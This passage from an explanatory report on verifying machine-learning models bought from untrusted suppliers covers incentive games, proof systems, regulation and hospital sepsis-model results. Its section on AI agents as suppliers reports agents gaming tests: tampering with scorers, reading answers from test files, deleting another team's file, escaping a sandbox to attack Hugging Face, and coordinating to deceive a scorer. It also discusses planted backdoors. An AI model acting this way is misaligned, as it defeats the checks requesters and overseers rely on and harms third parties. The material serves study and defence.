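Even with a perfect test, the supplier would sometimes cheat: x would be c / (p − U_b), or 5% in this example. This is because the requester cannot credibly promise to test. If the car maker could commit to testing every delivery, the supplier would do best to always deliver the good model. With the larger test, which costs €4,000, the car maker's average gain would then rise from about €38,000 to €42,500. DanKu's automatic scoring commits the requester to testing in this way.

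Li and colleagues also give an example in which an almost free test is useless. A good model is worth 1,000 to the buyer and costs 10, while a bad one is worth 11 and costs 9. A buyer who orders the good model and receives the bad one still gains 1 by keeping it, so it has no reason to test, which leaves the seller no reason to be honest. The buyer therefore does best by ordering the bad model at 9, and both sides miss a very profitable sale. A price above 11 would at least give the buyer a reason to reject the bad model.

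The results describe incentives and do not measure how often real suppliers cheat. The game covers a single sale in which both sides know all the values and costs. A supplier who hopes for repeat business or fears a lawsuit has more reason to be honest. The game also leaves out suppliers who honestly believe a bad model is good. A more accurate test would help with these suppliers, but a higher penalty for deception would not.

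### AI agents as suppliers

When the supplier is an AI agent, a requester can measure directly how often it cheats by giving it many tasks and examining what it did. The security company Gray Swan began publishing such measurements in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

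| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The differences between the top and bottom of the table are much too large to be due to chance, but small differences mean little. For example, Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5. Gray Swan keeps its test items private and pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. The rates apply to Gray Swan's own scenarios, many of which have nothing to do with acceptance tests, so they are not the chance that a model delivered to a requester is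 fraudulent.

Cheating can be far more common on other tasks. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) examined 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks in which an agent must find a hidden piece of text. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the time but solved the task honestly only 26.1% of the time, so 37.1% of the passes involved cheating. Some agents searched the internet for published solutions, and others read the answer from the testing system's own files. NIST calls it "solution contamination" when an agent obtains such information during a test, which is leakage even if the model's training data were clean.

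Forbidding cheating reduces it but does not eliminate it. With the strictest of Kouremetis's instructions, which listed the prohibited actions and warned that cheating meant automatic failure, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and for four models the instructions made cheating more common. Asking the agent afterwards is also unreliable. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models tested by Britain's AI Security Institute took prohibited shortcuts and, when asked, called this wrong less than half the time. The institute used another language model to look for cheating in the records of the agents' actions, and treats its counts as lower bounds because that model can miss cases.

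The wording of the requester's order also affects what agents deliver. Frochte and Schmidt's agents delivered better models when they knew the acceptance rule. But in Vaid's experiments (*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, 2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after learning that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most agents copied the teammate's cheat even when it was rejected. A requester can apply these findings by telling agents the required score without showing them the test cases, and by hiding each agent's submissions from the others.

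Hiding test cases from an agent takes more care than hiding them from most human suppliers. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A car maker that orders a model from an agent should therefore keep its challenge photographs and scoring program on a computer the agent cannot reach, and copy the finished model there for the test.

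## Proof systems and repeated training as checks beyond the test

In all the checks so far, the supplier hands over a model and the requester examines it without further help. But the supplier usually has more data and computing power, and it knows how it trained the model. The requester can use this by asking the supplier questions whose answers are easy to check and hard to fake. Computer scientists call such an exchange an *interactive proof*. The supplier is the *prover*, which may lie and may have unlimited computing power. The requester is the *verifier*, which has few resources but can ask questions the prover cannot predict.

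### Whether a better model was possible

*Interactive Proofs For Verifying ML* (Shafer, 2026) gives the example of a seller who wants $1,000,000 for a model that is right 80% of the time. That is a good result if noise in the task keeps any model from exceeding 81%, and a poor one if a competent supplier could reach 95%. A challenge test can confirm the 80%, but it provides no evidence about what accuracy was achievable.

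PAC verification, which Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues introduced in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), addresses this gap. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". The requester and the supplier agree on a class of models, such as all decision trees of a certain size. Write L(h) for the error rate of a model h on the tested distribution, and opt for the lowest error rate of any model in the class. The model that the requester accepts must satisfy

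L(h) ≤ opt + ε

A protocol has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

- **Completeness:** if the supplier is honest, the requester ends up with a model that satisfies the inequality.
- **Soundness:** whatever a dishonest supplier does, the requester either rejects or ends up with a model that satisfies it.

An ordinary challenge test is enough if the requester already knows that opt, the lowest error rate of any model in the class, is close to zero, because any model with few errors is then close to the best. The number of examples the test needs does not depend on the VC dimension d of the class, whereas the number needed for learning is proportional to d. If the requester doesn't know that opt is close to zero, they need a lower bound on it, which is a claim about every model in the class, including those nobody has built.

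Sometimes the supplier can prove such a claim with very little information. Suppose a bank approves applicants whose credit score reaches a cut-off, and the supplier's cut-off gives the wrong decision for 11% of applicants. To show that no other cut-off does much better, the supplier claims that 10% of applicants score below 600 but would repay, and that another 10% score 600 or more but would default. Any cut-off of 600 or higher refuses everyone in the first group, and any lower one approves everyone in the second. Every cut-off is therefore wrong for at least 10% of applicants, and the bank only has to check the two percentages on fresh records.

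Verification saves examples when there are many cut-offs, say one for each of d postcodes. Learning them takes a number of examples proportional to d. The supplier's proof now consists of 2d percentages, and estimating each one separately would save nothing. But testing whether the complete list is right takes only about √d examples, partly because the bank can look at repeats. If some combinations recur more often than the list predicts, the list is wrong. For 10,000 postcodes, the bank needs on the order of 100 examples instead of 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In return, it has to accept a looser guarantee, L(h) ≤ 2 opt + ε. Shafer's lecture also shows that verifying any class of VC dimension d takes at least on the order of √d/ε² random examples if they may follow any distribution, which limits such savings.

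For other classes, the supplier's help hardly reduces the number of examples the requester needs. Suppose the right answer is always "yes", but every model in the class answers "no" on exactly half the possible inputs. The best model is the one whose mistakes fall on the inputs that occur least often, so the requester must find out which inputs those are. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues proved that for some classes of this kind, verifying takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

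*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) extended the favourable cases to rules that depend on only k of their inputs. The requester needs on the order of 2^k random examples, however many inputs there are, because the supplier finds the relevant inputs. For k = 5, that is 32 times a constant, whether an application form has 20 yes-or-no questions or 20,000. The result assumes that all combinations of answers are equally likely, which is not true of loan applications. Gur and colleagues also proved that a constant number of labelled examples is enough for any class of yes-or-no rules if the honest supplier has unlimited computing power, which no real supplier has.

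*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, July 2026) gives a more general recipe. The supplier sends a model and a description of the whole distribution of labelled inputs. The requester uses its own examples to check that no model in the class would have a noticeably different error rate under that description than under the real distribution. It can then calculate opt from the description without further data. For rules that answer "yes" on k separate intervals, such as several income ranges, this takes on the order of √k/ε² examples, which is optimal. When ε is 1%, that is about a tenth of the previous bound. For k rectangles in several dimensions, the number of examples grows as k^(6/7) times a power of log k. With 10,000 rectangles in two dimensions, k^(6/7) is about 2,700, but the logarithmic factor more than cancels that reduction.

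None of these results covers the large neural networks that recognise road signs. The guarantee is also relative to the class of models considered, and the best model in a poorly chosen class may still be useless. A car maker that wants to know whether 98% is good will probably learn more by ordering a second model and comparing the two.

### Having suppliers label the test and check each other

Labels are often the most expensive part of a test. Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues describe how an untrusted supplier can provide most of them. The car maker first freezes the delivered model so that the supplier can no longer change it. The car maker then labels 300 photographs, secretly mixes them with 18,100 unlabelled ones, and has the supplier label all 18,400. If the supplier gets any of the 300 wrong, the car maker rejects.

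If a supplier falsifies 1% of the labels, there is only a 5% chance that none of the false ones are among the 300 photographs the car maker labels itself. The car maker can therefore estimate the model's accuracy to within about two percentage points, one for sampling and one for undetected false labels. But an honest supplier that mislabels one photograph in 1,000 fails this check 26% of the time.

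Canetti, Linder and Wagaman (2026), in *Refereed Learning*, reduce the requester's own work to a single label by using two suppliers with opposing interests. They have in mind a researcher choosing between two models that predict how proteins interact, where each right answer may take an expensive laboratory experiment. For two road-sign models, the procedure would be as follows:

1. The car maker draws unlabelled photographs at random and sends the same ones to both suppliers.
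2. Each supplier reports the right answer for every photograph.
3. If the two lists agree, the car maker uses them.
4. If they differ, the car maker picks one disputed photograph and determines the answer itself. It discards the list of the supplier that got this photograph wrong and uses the other list in full.
5. It scores both models with the remaining labels and chooses the better one.

The table shows how many right answers each party must determine to keep the chosen model's error rate at most η above the better one's. It leaves out constants, and the figures in brackets are for η = 1%.

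| Help available | Requester | Each supplier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/η² (10,000) | none |
| One untrusted supplier | 1/η (100) | 1/η² (10,000) |
| Two competing suppliers | 1 | 1/η² (10,000) |

The proof requires at least one of the two suppliers to be honest. If both have falsified labels, the one that happens to be right about the disputed photograph may have lied about hundreds of others. Canetti and colleagues expect that competition can often take the place of honesty, since each supplier gains by exposing the other, and they note that a company already uses a related protocol commercially with competing participants. Competition does not protect the car maker if the suppliers collude or make the same mistake, as eight of Frochte and Schmidt's agents did with the sled, because no dispute would arise. The car maker could also happen to check the one photograph that an honest supplier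 mislabeled, and would then rely on the liar's list.

Choosing between two models is harder when both are very accurate. If one errs once in a million inputs and the other twice, random inputs will hardly ever show which is better. Only inputs on which the models disagree matter. On yes-or-no questions, a model that errs at least twice as often as its rival is wrong on at least two thirds of these inputs. With 25 random inputs on which they disagree, picking the model that is right more often identifies the better one about 96% of the time.

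The requester cannot search for inputs on which the models disagree, so it has the suppliers find them and prove that they did not pick favourable ones. Suppose each input is 30 bits long, so there are about a billion possible inputs, and supplier A states that the models disagree on 1,000. A must also state how many of these lie in each half of the list of inputs. If the true total is 1,200, at least one of these figures is wrong, and supplier B points to that half. A splits its figure for that half in the same way, and after 30 rounds its claim concerns a single input, which the requester checks. Once the requester knows the total, it picks a random position, such as the 417th disagreement, and uses the same counting method to confirm that exactly 416 disagreements come before the input the suppliers found.

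This lets the requester choose a model whose error rate is at most 1 + ε times that of the better model, however small both rates are, again with a single query to the ground truth. It requires knowing the probability of each input, and the suppliers may have to run both models on every possible input. There are about 10^30 possible black-and-white pictures of only 10 by 10 pixels. Canetti and colleagues proved that no general method avoids exponential running time for the suppliers if they can only query the models. Having the models' full description would not help in general either, unless some famously hard logic problems are easier than computer scientists believe. Only the version in the table is therefore realistic for photographs.

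### What zero-knowledge proofs certify

Suppliers often refuse to reveal their weights or training data. A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a prover convince a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The supplier first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without disclosing them, much as the hashes fixed the test data in DanKu. The supplier then proves statements about the committed model. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes proofs of training, testing and inference.

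| Proof of | What it certifies | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The stated procedure, run on the committed data, produced these weights | The data may be poor or contain doctored examples |
| Testing | The committed model achieved this score on the stated test data | The supplier may have trained on the test data |
| Inference | The committed model gave this answer to this input | The answer may be incorrect |

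Proofs of testing and inference together prevent a supplier from testing one model and delivering another. An online service could prove that each answer comes from the model that passed the test, which would remove the need for the statistical audits that providers can evade.

The requester can check these proofs with far less work than the original calculation. For example, most of the work in a neural network is multiplying matrices. To check that C = AB for matrices of 1,000 by 1,000, the requester can pick a random list of numbers r and test whether A(Br) = Cr. This takes about three million multiplications instead of a billion, and a wrong C almost never passes if the supplier had to state C before r was picked. Practical systems apply related ideas to the whole calculation. Producing the proof takes much more work than checking it.

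### What the proofs cost

Until recently, this overhead made proofs for large language models look impractical. *DiFR* (November 2025) reported that the zkLLM system took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. It also repeated an extrapolation that a text of 2,000 tokens would take 18 days, which assumes a separate pass for every token. The rates in *Sable* (November 2026) imply that zkLLM's 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens at once. If so, a supplier that proved the finished text in one pass would need about 13 minutes.

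Sable takes 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per weight and token, compared with 30.2 for zkLLM. For a model with 32 billion weights, that is about 30 to 50 seconds for 2,000 tokens. At the same rate, proving the results of a challenge test with 1,000 questions of 500 tokens each would take 2 to 3.5 hours, and a supplier could easily spend that long on a single acceptance decision. Part of the improvement over zkLLM comes from a faster processor, and Sable does not yet hide the weights. Another system, FlashProve, hides them and works at a similar speed.

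Proving time depends heavily on the tools and hardware. In *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), proving a pass of just 16 tokens through the smallest GPT-2 model, which has about 124 million weights, took 104 seconds on ordinary processors.

A requester willing to accept a weaker check can get one almost immediately. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), the supplier commits to all the intermediate values in a calculation and reveals only those along a path through the network. The commitment took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM needed 388 seconds to prove inference with a 7-billion-weight model. A supplier that altered a few values off the path could presumably escape one such check, but not many. Secure hardware is also fast, but Peng and colleagues point out that the requester then has to trust the manufacturer.

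Proving training still takes more computation because training involves so many steps. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per step, even though the method adjusts only a small set of added weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take about 47 hours, though a laptop can check the final proof in under a fifth of a second. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) covers proofs of training for models with 0.125 to 13 billion weights, but its performance figures are estimates, calculated by adding up measurements of individual operations rather than by timing complete training runs.

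### Having other firms repeat part of the training

A requester that has its own data and training recipe, and lacks only computing power, can check the training without cryptography. Jia, Wyllie and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training*, propose having several cloud providers repeat parts of it:

1. The requester sends the job to a primary server in segments of k training steps and collects the weights after each segment.
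2. For m segments, which the primary server cannot predict, it sends the same starting weights and instructions to n − 1 servers at other firms.
3. It compares the behaviour of all n resulting models, two at a time. The preferred measure hides random parts of some reference pictures and records how this changes each model's answers.
4. It looks for a tight cluster of distances, since honestly trained models should differ from one another only slightly.
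5. If the primary server's model is too far from the others to fit this cluster, it treats the server as malicious.

Jia and colleagues tested the method with eight honest servers and eight malicious ones, each of which planted a different backdoor. Over 15 runs, mostly on image classification, the method classified 239 of 240 servers correctly and wrongly flagged one honest server as malicious. It still detected the malicious servers when their operators knew how it worked and trained the backdoored models to imitate clean ones.

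The extra work is m × k × (n − 1) training steps. If the whole run has T steps and a server needs to tamper with only one of them, the chance that the requester checks that step is mk/T. The statistical test needed about six honest servers to be reliable. With eight servers, repeating a tenth of the run adds 70% to the training computation and has a 10% chance of including the tampered step. Repeating the whole run would take seven additional runs. These odds are a worst case, because a backdoor often fades unless the server keeps reinforcing it.

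The method assumes that malicious servers do not collude. If they plant the same backdoor and are at least as numerous as the honest servers, their models can form the tight cluster instead. The method can also fail when honest results vary too much. When Jia and colleagues raised the learning rate tenfold, the honest models no longer formed a recognisable cluster. Because the comparison uses ordinary inputs, it would also miss a cryptographically undetectable backdoor if a supplier could plant one in this kind of network. Very short training segments with fixed random numbers would make such a backdoor harder to hide, since honest servers should then return almost identical weights.

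### Inputs that nobody specified

A valid proof of training does not show how a model will behave on new kinds of input. The 50 image-recognition networks that D'Amour and colleagues trained varied widely in their accuracy on pixelated pictures, and they would have done so even if each had come with valid proofs of training and testing. If a firm trains a road-sign model on clear photographs exactly as agreed, replicated training will confirm this, but the model may still fail in snow. Replicated training would also not detect doctored examples in the requester's own data, because all the honest servers would train on them.

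Some proofs cover untested inputs, but only for properties that someone has stated mathematically. *Certified but Private* (2026) presents zero-knowledge proofs of mathematical guarantees about a network. One such guarantee might be that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer to a given picture, which covers more variations than anyone could test. Proving one guarantee took 45 seconds for a digit-recognition network with three layers of only 20 units. A car maker could ask for a guarantee about small changes in brightness, but it has no formula for every way snow can cover a sign.

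*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes models that prove each answer they give. Suppose a model gives 21 as the greatest common divisor of 1,071 and 462, along with the equation 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071 = 21. Anyone can check that 21 divides both numbers, and the equation shows that every other common divisor must divide 21. The answer is therefore certain to be right, even if the model has never seen such numbers and its supplier is dishonest. This works only for tasks whose answers have proofs that are easy to check, and nobody knows what would count as a proof that a snow-covered sign says "stop".

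For such tasks, a proof of training can still make other evidence more useful. Suppose the car maker learns that 20 models trained with a particular recipe all read at least 94% of snow-covered signs correctly. This is weak evidence about a delivered model if the supplier may have used another method or altered the weights afterwards. But suppose the supplier proves that it followed the recipe on the same data, using random numbers the car maker provided so that the supplier could not plant a backdoor through them. The car maker then has good reason to expect a similar result from the new model.

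## What happens in practice: official rules, contracts and results after deployment

US rules for banks and federal agencies call for much simpler checks than proofs of training. Buyers should test the model on their own data, compare its outputs with what later happens, and keep the right to stop using it. The rules leave the pass mark to the buyer, and some buyers never set one.

### Banks that cannot see inside a supplier's model

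In April 2026, three US banking regulators replaced SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on models, with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2. The new guidance covers complex methods that turn data into quantitative estimates, which would include a model that predicts loan defaults. The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

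Bank regulators recognise that a supplier may withhold its code, data and methods, but they still want the bank to have the model validated, by its own staff or by outsiders, and to understand the model's design, its performance and the data used to develop it. These expectations are hard to reconcile, since a bank can't examine training data it never receives. The guidance suggests partial substitutes, such as comparing the model with other models. It also mentions out-of-time testing, which uses data from a different period than the training data. For example, if a supplier trained a loan model on customers from 2019 to 2023, the bank could test it on customers from 2024. This would be a modest test of distribution shift.

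After a bank buys a model, the regulators want it to keep comparing the model's outputs with real results, which they call outcomes analysis. The bank can do this with only black-box access. For loans, however, the results are slow and incomplete, because a default can take years and the bank never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A model that wrongly refuses a whole group of good customers can therefore look accurate in the bank's records.

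The guidance is not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law. The guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to control them through its general risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a notice from the regulator of national banks, announced a plan to ask for information on how banks use these systems.

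### Federal agencies and their own test data

Federal agencies have firmer instructions. The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025), or M-25-22, applies to contracts that agencies put out to tender from 30 September 2025. It exempts national security systems and ordinary commercial products that include some AI, such as a word processor that corrects spelling.

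Agencies must test the proposed systems as far as practicable before choosing a supplier. Their contracts must also let them evaluate the system regularly afterwards, for example every quarter. Independent evaluations are essentially challenge tests, and agencies must run them on data they have defined themselves. The vendor should have no access to these data, to guard against leakage, and the data should be as similar as possible to what the system will process in use, to guard against distribution shift.

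Federal guidance from 2024 also told agencies to check that vendors were not training on known test data. The main text of M-25-22 does not mention this kind of overfitting, which remains a risk with published benchmarks. The memo lets agencies have the vendor run the tests if the agencies supervise the testing closely and get results detailed enough to verify or reproduce where practical.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the federal government, has added a contract clause for large language models. The law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* gives the clause's effective date as 19 October 2026. The clause applies when an agency buys a chatbot, an AI agent or a similar product that processes government data. GSA issued it as a deviation from its existing regulations, so it took effect before formal rulemaking.

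The government may run automated assessments of the model's truthfulness, safety, bias and other qualities (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Under the June draft, it could do so unannounced and without disclosing its benchmarks in advance (Jenner & Block, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*). The final clause covers tests of the system as deployed and configured for its users (Zava, 2026, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*). Testing the deployed system protects an agency against a supplier who submits one model for testing and runs another in the service.

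But if the contractor runs the service, the test questions pass through its computers, which is hard to reconcile with the memo's advice to keep test data from the vendor. The memo suggests that agencies consider testing on government-owned systems, but that would not show how the contractor's own service behaves. An agency could test in both places, using new questions each time it tests the contractor's service.

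Under the June draft, contractors also did not have to disclose model weights, source code or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An agency could therefore run a challenge test but could not insist on a backdoor detector that examines the weights.

### Acceptance without a pass mark

All these tests assume that the requester knows what a good result would be. *Requirements Nobody Wrote Down* (Ferreira, Steinmacher and colleagues, 2026) studies a Brazilian government project in which nobody had decided that. A team of data scientists built a classifier to sort by theme the more than 60,000 citizen proposals on Brazil's national participation platform. The team worked under a cooperation agreement between public bodies rather than an ordinary purchase, but somebody still had to decide whether the classifier was good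 enough.

Ferreira and colleagues examined 43 documents from 15 months of the project and interviewed six people who had worked on it or overseen it. From the documents, they reconstructed 95 requirements and criteria. The project team had formally recorded only 38 of these, and none of the 17 criteria for the project's success.

The participants had no shared numerical threshold. One expected a high hit rate but admitted that nobody had defined one. Another noticed that the others could not understand the result from its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms in one number. Instead, people looked at examples and asked whether each proposal belonged under its theme. Launching also required a political judgement about whether the system was mature enough not to damage the platform's credibility.

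People also disagreed about what the correct labels were. Several people handled a list of categories before it was rejected as not what the project needed, and the team eventually adapted an official government vocabulary. The director of the body that had requested the platform thought this vocabulary reflected how the administration speaks, not citizens. The director also pointed out that almost every proposal involves several policies, but the team had limited the output to two categories. A challenge set would have needed agreed labels for these proposals, and a classifier could have matched those labels well and still not been very useful.

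Experts who looked at a sample thought the classification was "still very far off". But judging by example gave no standard for assessing the next version. Nobody evaluated whether the classifier was useful, and Ferreira and colleagues found no evidence that it ever went into production.

This was a single project, and the lead researcher had worked on the AI team. Under a commercial contract, both sides would probably have to write more down, since payment depends on what is written. The car maker can easily write down the 98%, but it also has the harder task of deciding what counts as the right answer when a sign is half covered or two signs appear in one photograph.

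### A hospital model that failed, and its successor

Hospitals have published detailed results for models they bought. The best-known of these models predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection in which early treatment can save lives. Epic Systems, whose patient-record software many US hospitals use, released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). They measured an AUC of 0.63, whereas Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. The model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. The 2026 preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of AUCs elsewhere from 0.47,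 slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest several reasons. The model used antibiotics as an input, which doctors usually prescribe when they already suspect an infection. Using this input resembles the shortcuts researchers have found in laboratory experiments. Epic had also measured success against labels that did not follow a clinical definition of sepsis. An honest supplier could easily make both mistakes.

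Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different algorithm, which combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested this version on 227,091 hospital visits and stays at four health systems, after each system had adjusted it and put it into use. The table shows the results when each system's alert threshold was set to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

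| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Threshold (0–100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

This time the results supported the supplier's figures. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites, and only Michigan's result fell slightly below that range. The old version, which ran in the background on the same patients, had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and did worse than the new one at every site.

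Even so, most alerts were false alarms. As with backdoor detectors, the share of flags that are correct depends on how common the problem is. MetroHealth had the highest AUC and wrongly flagged only 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 12% in Oregon. But sepsis was more than three times as common in Oregon, so a larger share of its alerts were correct. A hospital therefore can't tell from the supplier's AUC alone how many false alarms to expect. It also has to choose its own threshold, since the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37.

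Wong and colleagues calculated the 60% after excluding, on Epic's advice, patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour and had no blood count yet. The exclusion removed between 9.8% and 30.1% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. If the excluded cases count as missed, the model caught 42% to 54% of all cases.

If doctors act on a model's alerts while it is being tested, their actions can also affect whether those alerts are counted as correct. The researchers counted an infection as suspected if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to do both was more likely to be counted as correct. An alert that led to early treatment and prevented organ damage could instead be counted as a false alarm. The study cannot show how large either effect was.

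### Trial use without consequences

A hospital can avoid this problem by running the model without showing anyone its predictions. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, did this at the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. They trained the second version of Epic's model on about 250,000 earlier visits and stays. From March to August 2024, the model scored 198,494 new ones, and the hospitals stored the scores where doctors would not see them.

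The model's AUC was 0.89. At a threshold chosen to balance missed cases against false alarms, it caught 82.4% of sepsis cases, and 11.4% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That comes to about 250 flagged patients a day across the nine hospitals, of whom about 29 had sepsis. Managers could therefore judge, before switching on the alerts, whether their staff could cope with them.

The trial also showed how much the score depended on the definition of sepsis. Dutta and colleagues used three established definitions, which applied to 2.9%, 2.0% and 1.2% of the visits and stays and gave AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. The score also depends on how the tester counts predictions. In the preprint on patient- and prediction-level evaluation, the second version had an AUC of 0.86 when the researchers gave each patient one result, but 0.62 when they judged every prediction separately. A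 contract that specifies only "an AUC of at least 0.85" would leave plenty of room for the parties to disagree in good faith about whether the model met it.

The overall figure also included many easy cases. About two thirds of the patients went home from the emergency department, and only 0.3% of them had sepsis. Among those admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. This figure is more useful to a hospital that wants to know which of its sicker patients are in danger.

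A silent trial covers only the conditions that occur while it runs. This one did not include winter, when respiratory infections are more common. Because no doctor saw the alerts, the trial also could not show whether they would help patients. Wong and colleagues' study of live alerts did not show this either, because it measured how well the model predicted sepsis, not whether patients did better.

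Small organisations may have to run much longer trials to see enough cases. At its usual rate, Mass General Brigham would see over 1,000 sepsis cases in 30 days, but its two smallest hospitals would average about nine each. If the model caught seven of nine, its true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 40% to 97%.

In a silent trial, the car maker would let the model read signs in cars on Norwegian roads while the drivers ignored its output. After a winter, the car maker could label a sample of the recorded photographs and use them to test the model in snow. That would take months, but it would produce the labelled photographs that the methods for predicting performance in snow are designed to work without.

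### Monitoring after acceptance

Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC for each week of their five-and-a-half-month trial and detected no decline. This is reassuring for that period but provides little evidence about later years, when treatments, record-keeping and the mix of patients may all change.

A requester can work out in advance how quickly its monitoring would detect a decline. Suppose the car maker labels 200 random photographs from its cars each month and investigates whenever the model gets nine or more wrong. If the true accuracy is still 98%, the chance of a false alarm is 2% in any month and about 22% over a year. If accuracy has fallen to 95%, the check has a 67% chance of detecting the decline in the first month and an 89% chance within two months. But if the model fails only on one rare sign, the monthly sample will probably miss it, as the original test did.

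Monitoring is useful only if somebody acts on the results. Wong and colleagues report, from Epic's own figures, that more than 100 health care organisations were still using the first version of Epic's sepsis model in August 2025. By then, the Michigan results had been public for four years and the replacement had been available for nearly three. Wong and colleagues also note that health systems commonly install such tools without testing them on their own patients.

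### Retesting when the supplier changes the model

An update can make earlier test results irrelevant, so the requester needs to know about it and have time to test the new version. Under the GSA clause, as Zava describes it, a contractor must make reasonable efforts to offer the old and new models side by side before withdrawing the old one, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one. The contractor must also report certain harmful changes, such as weaker safeguards or less truthful answers, but the deadline is seven days after it identifies them, so the report does not serve as advance warning.

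Many contractors resell access to another company's model and do not control when it is retired. They have five business days to pass on the original supplier's notice and must make best efforts to provide the replacement as soon as it is available. Zava gives the example of Anthropic, which announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire one of its Claude Sonnet models on 30 November. A reseller that used all five business days would have left its customers 54 days to test a replacement.

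Running both versions at once makes the comparison much more reliable. Wong and colleagues scored the same patients with both versions of the sepsis model, so a change in the patients cannot explain why the new one did better. A hospital that compares this year's results for the new model with last year's for the old one cannot separate the effect of the new model from the effect of a change in patients. Running both versions is of little use, however, to a requester that has no labelled examples ready.

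M-25-22 encourages agencies to require that a new version meet performance standards before deployment, and that the supplier return to the old version if the new one falls short. It also suggests that agencies consider asking for notice of new AI features. These are recommendations, but the memo's provisions on regular evaluation are mandatory. Neither kind of provision reveals a change that the supplier fails to report, so a requester that uses an online service has reason to repeat its test even when the supplier has announced no change.

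### What the requester can do if the model fails

The GSA clause lets the government suspend use of the model at any time. Under the June draft, the suspension could last only until the contractor had dealt with the performance problem. If the government ends an order because of the contractor's failure, the contractor may have to pay for removing the system, but only up to 25% of the order's value, according to Will. On a $2 million order, the cap would be $500,000.

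There is little evidence yet on whether such terms improve what suppliers deliver. The clause had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December 2026, and the hospital studies did not examine contracts. The argument for these terms is mainly about incentives. If Li and colleagues' game is a good guide, a fixed schedule of tests should deter suppliers more than a right to test, which a busy agency may never use.

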